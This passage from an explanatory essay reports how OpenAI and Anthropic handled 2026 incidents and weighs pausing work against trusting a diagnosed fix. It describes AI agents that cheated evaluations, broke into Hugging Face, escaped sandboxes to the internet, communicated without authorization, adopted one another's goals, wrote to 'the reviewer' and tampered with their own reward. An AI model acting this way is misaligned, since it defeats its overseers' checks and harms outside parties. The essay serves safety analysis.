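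The repairs were more specific. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes scoring agents on how they complete a task as well as whether they do, and rewarding them for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI was also building training environments to teach its agents to distrust unauthorized instructions, including those from other agents.

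To test whether models still behaved this way, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and added tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach these targets in 56% of tests, while the newer Astra never did. This is encouraging, but the two models differ in many other ways, and a test modelled on one incident is weak evidence about other kinds of failure.

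In September, another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that agents had escaped and reached the internet during these exercises, but that it found no easy way for them to do so while evading its monitors.

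Anthropic had gone through a similar sequence before its July incidents. In February, its engineers noticed a model in training writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that didn't mention one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training by returning to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments.

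In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated the flagged ones only after repairing them. The freeze also delayed changes to sound environments. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks and built a classifier to detect escape attempts. Most training then resumed, but some environments stayed paused until someone could review them by hand.

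*Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that each company paused only the parts of its work that it couldn't yet trust. The training pause was plausibly much more expensive for Anthropic than the pause in evaluations. Neither company has published figures that show how much capability it gave up. OpenAI mentions only "great cost and delays to frontier research".

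### How far the companies blame the reward

Fortune (2026) reports that both companies pointed to their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. Neither company claims the environments were the only source.

OpenAI calls the agents' attempts to cheat by looking up solutions "a primary driver" of the incident. It names three other patterns: persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their improvised message board.

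Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating. They kept going because documents they had found online led them to believe that the scoring program also checked how they got the answer. OpenAI's version didn't, so the rest of the intrusion couldn't have raised their scores. Correcting a reward may not be enough if a model acts on a mistaken guess about how the reward works.

OpenAI also hadn't applied its usual safeguards. In a later test, the standing instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and says this may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques in July.

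Anthropic has stronger evidence, from an experiment, that flawed rewards can cause such behaviour. It trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models.

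The experiment doesn't show how much flawed rewards contributed to the July incidents. Anthropic hypothesizes that they were partly responsible, but says that cheating in training was not the sole cause. It also mentions that the models had been told they had no internet access when they did, and that one fictional target had the same name as a real website. Repairing the reward would not have fixed either problem.

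### How sure a diagnosis has to be

When several causes may be at work, a designer has to decide whether to trust a diagnosis enough to give up a generic limit. Suppose a system would produce 100 units of useful work if it never failed. A generic limit keeps 60 of them. A diagnosed fix keeps 95 if the diagnosis is right, but leads to a net loss of 50 if it is wrong, because the failure continues without the limit. Finding the fix costs 5. If p is the probability that the diagnosis is right, the fix is worth

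95p − 50(1 − p) − 5 = 145p − 55.

This is more than 60 when p is above about 79%.

The designer could also apply the fix and loosen the limit instead of removing it. Suppose this keeps 85 units if the diagnosis is right and 30 if it is wrong. It is then worth

85p + 30(1 − p) − 5 = 55p + 25,

which is more than 60 when p is above about 64%. Removing the limit entirely becomes the best choice only when p is above 89%.

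The thresholds depend heavily on how bad the worst outcome is. In the table, a loosened limit is assumed to let through a tenth of the loss, so a wrong diagnosis leaves 35 units minus that amount. With a loss of 50, this gives the 30 units in the example.

| Loss if the diagnosis is wrong | Confidence needed, fix alone | Confidence needed, fix with a loosened limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 60% |
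| 50 | 79% | 64% |
| 200 | 90% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 87% |

A loosened limit is worth keeping only if it works against the failure in question. If it did not reduce the loss of 50, the designer would need 85% confidence to use it with the fix, compared with 79% to use the fix alone. A weak KL penalty might fail in this way to protect against a rare but disastrous answer.

Overconfidence is another reason to keep some limit. Suppose designers are right only 75% of the time when they say they are 90% sure. They expect the fix alone to be worth about 76 units, but it is worth about 54, less than the generic limit they gave up. With a loosened limit, the fix would still be worth about 66.

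Investigating the cause makes sense much more often than acting on the result does. Suppose an investigation takes 5 units and will either make the designer 95% sure of the cause or reveal nothing. Before subtracting those 5 units, the fix alone is worth about 88 units at 95% confidence, which is 28 more than the generic limit. The investigation is therefore worthwhile if it has at least an 18% chance of success.

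### An order of work

These calculations support starting with a limit and replacing most of it later, because a temporary limit lowers average output only slightly. If a system runs at 60 units a week for two weeks while people find the cause, then at 95 for the next 24 weeks, it averages about 92. The main exception is a setting where mistakes are easy to undo and noise is the likely cause, as when someone picks the best of several drafts. A limit there would mostly lower quality, so the designer can start with the diagnosis.

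1. **Limit.** Stop or restrict the part of the system that can do harm, and save a version from before the failure. State in advance what evidence would justify loosening the limit.
2. **Diagnose.** Test for the different mechanisms, and check whether the failure has causes outside the reward, such as a misconfigured environment or a missing safeguard.
3. **Fix.** Repair the cause while the limit is still in force. Try the repaired system on the old failures and on new cases, and measure its useful performance as well as its rate of failure.
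4. **Loosen under watch.** Relax the limit in steps, keeping a measure of the goal that plays no part in training.

OpenAI followed much the same order earlier in 2026 with a model designed to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company paused internal use after the model got around restrictions meant to contain it. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. It trained the model to remember them better, added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, and replayed some situations where the model had misbehaved.

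The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access with cautious settings and gradually reduced unnecessary interruptions. However, it published this account on July 20, the same day it linked the Hugging Face attack to its agents. Its monitors of models' written reasoning didn't cover the evaluations in which those agents had been running. Fixing one part of a system doesn't justify loosening limits in another.

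A good condition for loosening a limit is also hard to state in advance. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree not to exceed a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that one of his suggested measures of capability is how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But later training can make a model more capable without changing this measure, so developers could exceed the agreed level while still appearing to comply. Pachocki therefore recommends combining several measures.

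Limits can also apply to releases. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria, then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

While loosening a limit, designers should go back to the stricter setting if:

- the proxy keeps rising while the held-out measure of the goal stalls or falls
- reviewers catch a smaller share of planted errors than before
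- the old exploit disappears and a new one takes its place
- flags arrive faster than people can examine them, or people start dismissing them without good reason
- the model begins to address or reason about whoever scores it, as Anthropic's model did in February
- a new model, task, tool or permission means that the original diagnosis may no longer apply

Any of these can be a false alarm, so designers also need a rule for what to do while they are still unsure. For its most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but that work can usually resume later, whereas a break-in at another company can't be undone.
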